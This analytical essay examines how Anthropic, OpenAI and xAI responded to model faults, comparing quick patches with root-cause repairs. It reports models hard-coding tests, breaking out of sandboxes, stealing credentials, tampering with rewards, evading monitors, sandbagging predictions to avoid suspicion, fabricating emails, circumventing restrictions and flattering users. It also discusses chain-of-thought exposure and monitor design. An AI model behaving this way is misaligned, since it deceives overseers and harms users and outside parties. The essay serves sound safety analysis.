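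Two other common remedies, mixing good data with the bad and training on good data afterward, had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked it to format its answer as code. When a model was trained first on the insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 good conversations, code-like prompts could still bring out misalignment. Adding good data to bad data is therefore a patch, although it can look like a repair because it changes the training set.

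Inoculation takes a developer little effort, since it only adds a line of text to the training prompt. It also reduces the harm from leaving a flawed task in place, which makes leaving it there more attractive. Inoculation is a reasonable choice for flaws nobody has found yet, but for a known flaw it could weaken the case for a repair that would also stop the hacking.

### Eighty flawed environments

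Anthropic's experience suggests how much work it takes to repair the tasks at full scale. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and problems arose faster than the company could fix them. In April, having also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the system behind them.

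During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic clearly took on root-cause work here, starting months before it disclosed any break-ins by its models. But it acted only once its reviews were under strain and years of messy code had built up, much as Repenning and Sterman's account of firefighting would predict.

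Researchers at the company then tested what might have happened without this work. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments with known loopholes. Models had exploited these loopholes in earlier training runs, or reviewers had found them during quality checks.

The resulting model cheated on programming tests and misbehaved in other settings too. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it carried on after describing its target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed to want it, and try repeatedly to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never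 made an unauthorized attack in the same simulations.

The model's reasoning focused heavily on getting a high score, and the model misbehaved when a grader was visible and a harmful action could meet the grader's criteria. Otherwise, it appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, unlike the model in the 2025 study. A broad audit consisting mostly of conversations and scenarios with nothing to score would therefore have missed the problem.

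Released models raise the same difficulty. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as its models later showed in security tests. It has since added tests for that behavior, including a misconfigured security exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. Such tests help only after someone has identified which situations trigger the behavior.

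The experiment exaggerates how often a model encounters loopholes in training, because all 80 of its environments had one, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its normal mix for faults of all kinds. Anthropic found that its production models did not behave this badly in the same simulations and attributes much of the difference to its repairs. It made that argument while explaining real incidents, so it had reason to stress how much it had invested. It also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment. The comparison with the earlier version of the model is stronger evidence, because it isolates the effect of the additional training.

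One of the researchers expects reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve, and recommends testing the environments and monitoring training, with inoculation to limit the damage from any hacking these measures miss. This approach uses inoculation, a quick fix, to supplement root-cause repairs rather than replace them.

### Cheaper research

If searching for causes takes too much staff time, AI agents might do some of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could see their scores on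 several benchmarks but not the test questions.

The best method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Monitors caught 39 cases of cheating, mostly attempts to rerun the same method until it got a lucky score, and none of those became a reported result.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, each given up to eight hours, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

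An agent still cost far less than a researcher, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors for training, while one researcher's eight-hour day would cost $1,200.

Most of the agents' methods were closer to patches. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own answers that contained no flattery. This may change the model's behavior quite broadly, but it doesn't identify the data or the reward that taught the model to flatter. If the developer later resumed reinforcement learning with the same faulty reward, the flattery could return. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training of that kind.

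The checks for side effects were also loose. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method still passed each time because, with so few test questions, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

An early trial on a much stronger model had more impressive results. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But a model that seeks rewards can easily pass a broad audit, so a good score is weaker evidence than it seems.

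How agents affect developers' choices depends on which work they make cheaper. In the invented example of padded answers, a year of patching cost $320,000 and the repair cost $400,000, including $150,000 for delay. If agents cut the $30,000 cost of each patch by 90% but didn't make repairs cheaper, patching would cost $212,000 and its advantage would grow. If they also cut the $250,000 cost of repair work by 90%, the repair would cost $175,000 and become the cheaper choice. An equal percentage cut favors the repair because more of its cost is work that agents can take over, while most of the cost of patching comes from continuing harm.

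For now, agents do best when a benchmark can measure their success, and benchmarks usually measure symptoms. Finding a cause means deciding whether a reward is faulty or whether a training task lets the model cheat, which is often a matter of judgment. In *TASTE*, models were close to chance at a related kind of judgment, picking the better of two research proposals. Agents may be better at checking environments for loopholes, because they can try to exploit a task and show that the exploit works. Human decisions on flagged environments were one of the bottlenecks before Anthropic's April freeze, so agents that could supply such proof would reduce the work needed for a repair the company already wanted to make.

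## Incident reports: how OpenAI and xAI responded to unwanted behavior

Like Anthropic in its account of its April freeze, OpenAI and xAI have published explanations of their own failures. Most give enough dates to check what the company did first and how long a deeper change took.

| Symptom | First response | Cause, according to the company | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users (released April 25, 2025) | Prompt edit after two days, rollback from the third | Too much weight on user feedback | New release rules within a week; less flattering model in August |
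| ChatGPT overuses "goblin" (measured November 2025) | None | Reward for an optional personality | Reward removed and data filtered by late April 2026; prompt instruction for GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI's long-running model works around restrictions (2026) | Pause in access | Persistence, and forgotten instructions | New tests, training and monitoring; limited access again by July |
| Grok raises violence against white South Africans (May 14, 2025) | Prompt corrected | Unauthorized prompt change | Public prompts and stricter review, announced by May 16 |
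| Grok praises Hitler (July 8, 2025) | Chatbot disabled after 16 hours | Old instructions revived by a code update | Code removed by July 11 |
| Grok 4 looks up Elon Musk's opinions (reported July 11, 2025) | Prompt edits by July 13 and 15 | The model's reasoning about its owner | Fix to the model promised, without a date |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users immediately noticed the change. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI later listed more serious effects, such as fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

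In its May 2 explanation, OpenAI traced the flattery mainly to the reward. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical example shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings carry 15% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.91 to 0.73. It still wins at 30%, but at 45% the flattering answer wins by 0.79 to 0.73. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight toward pleasing users would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they would make training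 favor the flattering answer.

The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said was the prompt behind the flattering version, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and tone. If the text is authentic, OpenAI's Sunday-night edit of the prompt may have removed a small part of the cause as well as suppressing the symptom. The reward was the larger cause, and a new prompt couldn't change what the model had learned from it.

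Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior already discouraged it. It released the update because users liked it, and has since called that the wrong decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this decision, since the company could measure users' approval but not its testers' unease.

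In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would add sycophancy tests to its review process. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. These promises address the review process that let the update through, so they are closer to a root-cause repair than the prompt edit or the rollback. They will prevent a repeat only if managers apply them when a popular model is ready to ship.

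### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Staff called the April update HH and the previous version, released in late March, GG.

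| Question | What OpenAI says | What The New York Times reports |
|---|---|---|
| Why did HH win? | Users in the A/B test liked it | They were also more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| Did testers identify the flattery? | Some sensed a problem, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on tests | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a Slack channel about sycophancy, according to three employees |
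| What was wrong with the training? | Several changes together weakened the primary reward signal | Staff had given too much weight to conversations users liked |
| What did the rollback restore? | A version with "more balanced responses" | A version that was also sycophantic |

OpenAI has not said that return visits decided the matter, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, which fits the newspaper's account. The two versions of what testers noticed are harder to reconcile. Staff may have discussed sycophancy informally without recording it as a test result, and OpenAI acknowledges that they had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

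In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and some employees objected, according to Nick Turley, who runs the product. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. A spokesperson said OpenAI watches it because people return to a product they find useful.

This is the most direct public evidence that commercial measures influenced a decision about alignment. It doesn't show that anyone expected HH to hurt people and released it anyway. HH was among the few candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, but the safety tests did not cover flattery. OpenAI could have had a flattery test sooner. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI already had work under way, though it apparently gave that work little priority before accelerating it after the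 scandal.

### The version OpenAI went back to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, which would include GG as well as HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further than GG because GG had improved at math, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of users until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

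OpenAI's choice of GG fits the incentive explanation better than its release of HH does. OpenAI knew by early May that it had overweighted user feedback, and it had older models without the last two updates. It kept a model it knew to be too flattering because the older ones were worse at other things. But switching to an older model would have taken those improvements away from users as well as from OpenAI, and a model that was both capable and less flattering required new training. Three months is not obviously slow for that. It is also unclear from the interviews how much less flattering an older version would have been.

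The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for all of these cases, since it was the default for only a few days and Altman was already receiving strange emails from enthralled users in March. Flattery was not the only fault. After the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also followed 981 people for a month and found that, on average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Even so, a company that trains its chatbot to increase daily use is encouraging heavier use, which is associated with harm.

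GPT-5 seems to have been an improvement. It validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. But some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", aiming to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

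*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, describes the kind of training behind GPT-4o's popularity. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on which ones they preferred. According to the Journal, early versions trained heavily on these preferences barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept relying on users' choices in later updates because users liked the results, despite warnings from some staff that overuse could make the model unsafe.

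In December 2025 Altman sent staff another urgent memo, which asked for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took this to mean more engagement, even if it made sycophancy worse. The phrase could also mean filtering the signals more carefully, which would be a root-cause repair. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation of the April failure, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of short-term feedback. If the company measures that satisfaction by counting return visits, the new signal would have favored HH too.

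Unlike padding, flattery can attract customers. In the decision model, the residual harm, H, can be negative for a fault that users enjoy, until a scandal or lawsuit changes that. Users' loyalty to GPT-4o shows how strong the demand can be. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, almost ten months after the bad update, users protested, partly because they found its successors cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, still used it every day.

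### The goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's other well-documented fault, a model's habit of mentioning goblins, is useful for comparison because no revenue depended on it. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, and use of "goblin" had risen much more. OpenAI did not find this alarming and took no action.

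The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time staff broke the figures down by user settings. The optional Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that setting. The Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language, could have been part of the reason. But when OpenAI checked its reward signals, it found that the one for the Nerdy personality favored the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

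That reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. Yet as mentions rose during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop:

1. The reward favors playful answers, some of which happen to contain a goblin.
2. The model writes more goblins.
3. Some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns from those examples that goblins belong in a good answer, and the next round starts from a higher rate.

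Removing the reward would stop the first step, but training on the examples already collected would still reinforce the habit, so OpenAI also had to filter its data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had. A search of its fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

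OpenAI put its instruction for GPT-5.5 in the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026) posted the text on April 28: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction was public because OpenAI had released Codex's code, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* remarked on how emphatic it was. On April 29, OpenAI published its explanation, along with a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want to allow mentions of creatures. This command in effect lets users run the removal test themselves.

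Timing explains this patch better than reluctance does, because GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI did repair the training of later models. It could perhaps have cleaned GPT-5.5's data and repeated part of its training, but that would have been a lot of work to remove a harmless habit. The four months between the first measurement and the retirement of the personality are a better example of neglect, though a mild one, since the early figures gave little reason to hurry. If the repair worked, models trained after it should not need the instruction. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a fault that users like, because this repair did not make the company less popular.

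### A model that kept going

In 2026 OpenAI ran into a more dangerous problem, in a model available only to some of its staff. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying and sometimes got around the restriction. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the sequence produced an outcome the company would never have approved. OpenAI's usual tests before giving staff access to a model had not revealed this behavior.

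OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on those tests made it safer in actual use. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, because models tended to lose track of them. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews all of the model's actions in a session together, rather than one at a time, and can pause the work until a user has looked at it. Users can also follow long sessions more closely.

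To check the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had gone several weeks without a serious circumvention. The report gives neither the number of situations nor the date of the pause. Recreating a situation is also an inexact test, because the model doesn't behave identically each time.

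Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for stopping and for describing the problem candidly, but argued that its response did not fix the central fault. In his view, the model put finishing its task ahead of its instructions and what the user plainly wanted. He doubted that forgetfulness explained much of this. Most of the measures catch attempts, and he had hoped to read that the model now rarely makes them. He wrote that developers who learn from early deployment can find the underlying problem, but that if they "patch the marginal issue over and over", a more capable model will eventually defeat the patches.

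OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment and argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. In its view, limited and closely monitored use exposes failures while they are still small, and each failure can become a test for the next model. In this case, the approach found faults that earlier tests had missed before the model reached the public.

The two positions are partly compatible. Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as an additional layer of protection, and OpenAI did train the model further, which may have changed the behavior itself. But the published results are mostly about the monitor. Comparing how often the model attempted forbidden actions before and after the training would show how much of the fault remained. Without that comparison, the monitor looks like a patch, and the training looks like a partial repair of unknown size.

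Mixing the two also carries some risk. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, models trained against a detector often learned to exploit its errors. If OpenAI used the monitor's verdicts as a reward, the model could learn to avoid detection. The company describes using the monitor only to interrupt sessions, which avoids that problem. Mowshowitz raised the most drastic alternative, abandoning the training run and rethinking the approach, but conceded that demanding this would currently seem unreasonable.

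An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the pause took down a popular system and slowed the company's own research. OpenAI therefore gave up something valuable to deal with a safety problem. But a model that ignores restrictions inside the company's own network also threatens the company, so OpenAI had a much stronger incentive to act here than it did with flattery.

### Grok's instructions

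Editing a prompt is usually a quick fix, but it repairs the root cause when the prompt caused the failure. Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, provides examples of both.

In May 2025 Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization early on May 14. According to the company's statement, as reported by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Correcting the prompt removed the cause but did not address how an employee could make such a change. xAI acknowledged that the person had bypassed its review process, and promised to prevent unreviewed changes, publish its prompts on GitHub and set up a team to watch for bad answers at all hours. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized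 modification'* noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions. The company noticed the bad posts the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then removed instructions individually and in combination to find which ones were responsible, and identified three. One praised Grok for not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, much like the line in GPT-4o's alleged prompt. The third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

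Testing instructions this way is a proper search for a cause, and it took xAI only days. Prompts are much easier to investigate than training because the company can rerun the same question with one line of the prompt removed and compare the answers. xAI removed the old code and reorganized the surrounding system.

xAI's explanation does not fully account for the failure. The company stressed that the faulty code was independent of the underlying language model, but it also said the instructions had made Grok ignore its core values in some circumstances. If a model abandons its values when asked to be blunt and engaging, the model itself has a weakness that different wording might expose again. Musk had blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget noted that some of the offensive posts came without such prompting.

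At least one of the relevant instructions was new. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had added a line to Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend, just before the failure, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI later removed that instruction from Grok 3's prompt, but Grok 4's prompt still allowed such claims if Grok could support them. The old and new instructions may have been dangerous only in combination, but xAI's list of three lines isn't enough to tell.

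The process that allowed these failures may matter more than any particular instruction. In May, xAI strengthened its checks on edits to the prompt, which had caused that month's failure, but the July instructions arrived through an update to other code. Checking Grok's answers after every update would have had a better chance of catching both failures.

xAI released Grok 4 that same month. When asked for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the war in Gaza, the model often searched X for Musk's views first, although its system prompt contained no instruction to do so. Willison, who reproduced the behavior, suggested that the model inferred whose opinion to adopt from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation.

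xAI responded by editing the prompt. On July 13, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a comment in the prompt read "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later, xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI openly described this patch as temporary, but in its July 15 statement it mentioned only the prompt edits, continued monitoring and further adjustments if needed.

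A related instruction shows why patches often need revision. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI told it not to consult outside sources about its own identity. The company later added the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025), presumably because users had found that they could get around the instruction with a direct request.

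### How companies choose what to report

A company that writes its own incident report decides which failures to explain and which facts to include. OpenAI did not mention testers' doubts or the lack of a test for sycophancy in its first post about GPT-4o, on April 29. Willison (2025) criticized that post as "relatively thin" and welcomed the May 2 version as similar to a good engineering report on a service outage. The May 2 version still left out return visits and the flattery in the model OpenAI had restored, and journalists made both public six months later. xAI emphasized code outside the model and did not explain why the model responded so badly to a few lines of text.

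Companies also have more reason to write up a failure they have solved than one they have not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 20 faults in a year, repairs the causes of 8 and patches the other 12. If it publishes reports on half of the repairs and a sixth of the patches, the public will see four repairs and two patches, and will conclude that the developer repairs two-thirds of its faults when the true share is 40%. The goblin report is the sort a company would enjoy publishing, because the fault was funny and harmless and the solution was satisfying. The report on the long-running model is harder to explain this way, because it describes an embarrassing problem that OpenAI does not say it has fully solved.

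Journalists introduce the opposite bias, since they look for failures that hurt people or involve a conflict inside the company, and unhappy employees may be more willing to talk. Outsiders also see a larger share of the patches developers make in prompts than of the changes they make in training. Anyone could read the goblin instruction in Codex's public code before OpenAI had explained it, but an extra penalty in the reward or a careful repair to the data would have stayed hidden.

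## Anthropic's reports on successive models: which faults came back

A company can choose which incidents to write up, but it has less control over the results of a test it repeats on every new model. With each major release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Comparing the cards shows whether a fault that Anthropic worked on in one model came back in a later one.

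### Reward hacking after Claude Sonnet 3.7

Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tasks. When it couldn't get its code to pass a test, it would add a line that detected the test and returned the expected answer. Anthropic did not notice this until late in the model's training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the next generation, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, lists the company's measures against reward hacking, most of which addressed root causes. Staff closed loopholes in the training environments, made the reward harder to exploit and changed the task instructions to match the reward more closely. They also trained reviewers to recognize hacks and tested for hacking throughout training.

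Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives later models' results on two of the same kinds of test. One uses programming problems from Anthropic's training set on which earlier models were prone to cheat. The other uses tasks with no honest solution, for example because a test contains a bug, so the model must either report the problem or cheat. Anthropic runs these impossible tasks twice, the second time with a prompt that asks the model to report faulty tests and not to hard-code answers. The table shows how often each model cheated.

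| Model | Tempting problems from training | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 78% | 80% |
| Opus 4 | 9% | 51% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4 | 4% | 51% | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 50% | 23% |

Cheating on the problems from training had disappeared by Opus 4.5. Cheating on the impossible tasks fell by about a third after Sonnet 3.7 and then stayed near 50% in every model except the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's repairs seem to have worked on the kind of problem used in training and only partly elsewhere. Most real tasks have an honest solution, so a rate of 50% on impossible tasks doesn't mean that these models cheat half the time in ordinary use.

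The last column shows how well one quick fix worked, which was to tell the model not to cheat. The instruction made no difference to Sonnet 3.7, so its users had no easy fix. It cut Sonnet 4's cheating to 7%, but Opus 4.5 still cheated on 35% of the tasks.

The two cards have no model in common, and Anthropic may have changed the tasks or the classifier that identifies cheating, so comparisons within a card are safer than comparisons between them. Anthropic has also corrected some of the figures. It first reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time when told not to, then raised this to 19%. A caption in the card still lists the instruction as reducing Opus 4's cheating more than ninefold, but the reduction is less than threefold with the corrected figures.

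In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model cheated less on impossible tasks than all previous models, with and without the instruction. Anthropic calls the difference slight in a caption. Going by the earlier cards, Mythos Preview would have had to beat Haiku 4.5's 30% and Sonnet 4's 7%. That would be a large improvement on Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had probably either changed the test or compared Mythos Preview only with recent models.

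Anthropic also describes new forms of cheating in the same card. In about 0.05% of training episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shorten its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. In one test of research skills, it found the answers it was supposed to predict. It considered submitting almost perfect predictions, then chose less accurate ones because perfect scores might look suspicious. Anthropic had not seen this in similar tests of earlier models, perhaps because those models had found fewer chances to cheat. If a model chooses ways of cheating that are hard to notice, a falling rate of detected cheating is weaker evidence that it cheats less.

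Anthropic did remove one cause during that model's training. In February 2026, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits. Customers didn't have the model yet, so the fix was not a response to their complaints. But a coding agent that games its tasks is also a worse product, so the decision doesn't show how much Anthropic would spend to fix a fault that doesn't hurt its business.

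### Two faults that training reduced

A new problem in Opus 4.6 was that it took liberties when operating a computer. Anthropic tested this with tasks it had secretly made impossible, such as forwarding an email that wasn't in the inbox, and found that the model sometimes made up the email and sent it. It took such liberties more often than earlier models did, even when the system prompt discouraged them, so an instruction would have been a poor patch. Mythos Preview did this much less often on an updated version of the test and responded well to the same kind of instruction. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the test had changed.

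When users asked politically sensitive questions in the language of a country that restricts political speech, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave answers closer to the position of that country's government than their answers in English. Anthropic credits targeted training with greatly reducing this gap in Opus 4.5, but it grew slightly again in Opus 4.6.

In the card's example, someone asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China. Sonnet 4.5 simply agreed. Opus 4.5 added the view of Tibet's government-in-exile and described a military occupation in 1950. Opus 4.6 mentioned that some Tibetans want independence or more autonomy, but left out the exile government and the occupation. A single example is weak evidence, but this one matches the averages.

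### Reasoning exposed to the reward

Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to see whether it intends to misbehave, and this works best if the reward never depends on the reasoning. Suppose a model cheats on two attempts at a task but mentions the cheating in its reasoning only the first time. A judge that sees the reasoning will give the first attempt a lower score. Training then teaches the model to stop mentioning its cheating, which is easier than learning to solve the task.

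Anthropic tries to avoid training against a model's chain of thought (CoT), but Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases in which it did so. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if the AI is untrustworthy.

The first case was Claude Opus 4, in 2025. Redwood attributes it to unclear priorities, since Anthropic staff apparently had no shared understanding that they should avoid basing the reward on the model's reasoning.

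The second was Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic disclosed a technical error that let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. All of these episodes involved simulated users who asked for long reports on subjects related to misuse, and they occurred disproportionately late in training.

The third error was much larger, affecting about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing, so the figure in the Opus 4.6 card had understated that model's exposure. According to a passage quoted by one of Redwood's readers, the error was limited to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments.

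Redwood argues that after noticing the second error, Anthropic should have changed its development process, at least enough to prevent another leak of this kind. Its larger worry is that as companies hand more of their research to AI systems, people will have less time to check each step, and mistakes like these could make a dangerous model look safe. A company that plans to rely on safety tests needs to know that it hasn't accidentally trained its models to pass them.

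Redwood suspects that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that one person could have found the third error in a few hours while it was affecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and could have built a fairly reliable way to catch such faults before training in a couple of weeks.

Redwood suggests, among other checks, reading exactly what the reward function received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 do is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. This check would therefore almost certainly have caught the third error, provided the reader knew what to look for. It would have missed the second error about 99% of the time. A more sensitive check would replace only the reasoning in recorded episodes and see whether the reward changes. A program could run this test on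 a very large number of episodes.

Redwood calls its reconstruction wild speculation, and the timing is a partial defense of Anthropic. The company published the Opus 4.6 card in early February 2026 and had a version of Mythos Preview in internal use by February 24, so it had little time to act on the second error before the third did its damage. It had far longer to act after Opus 4, although a clearer policy alone would not have caught a technical fault.

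Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations and fixed them during its April freeze on changes to training environments. Every reward and environment now has to meet a common specification, with technical safeguards against scoring the chain of thought. Each environment that needed repair also had to pass a new review before staff could use it again. These changes are close to what Redwood wanted, though Anthropic's later account of its repairs doesn't mention Redwood. The freeze took far more work than Redwood's estimate, but it also dealt with other faults, so this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

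If that estimate is roughly right, cost can't explain why Anthropic failed to prevent the third error. The case then looks more like the butane problem at the Lima refinery, where staff put off a cheap repair for years. Anthropic's reviews of its environments were falling behind, and staff could easily have postponed a small job with no clear owner.

The harm is hard to measure. In one test, Anthropic tells a model to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. But Anthropic suggests other causes for the drop. Opus 4.6 learned partly from examples of earlier models' reasoning, and it sometimes reasons in its answers, which training does score. Redwood guesses that the accidental exposures are not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

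If exposure taught one model to leave things out of its reasoning, and developers use those examples of its reasoning to start training the next model, the next model may leave things out too. Fixing the reward wouldn't remove the omissions from the examples, just as removing OpenAI's goblin reward didn't remove the mentions of goblins already in its training data.

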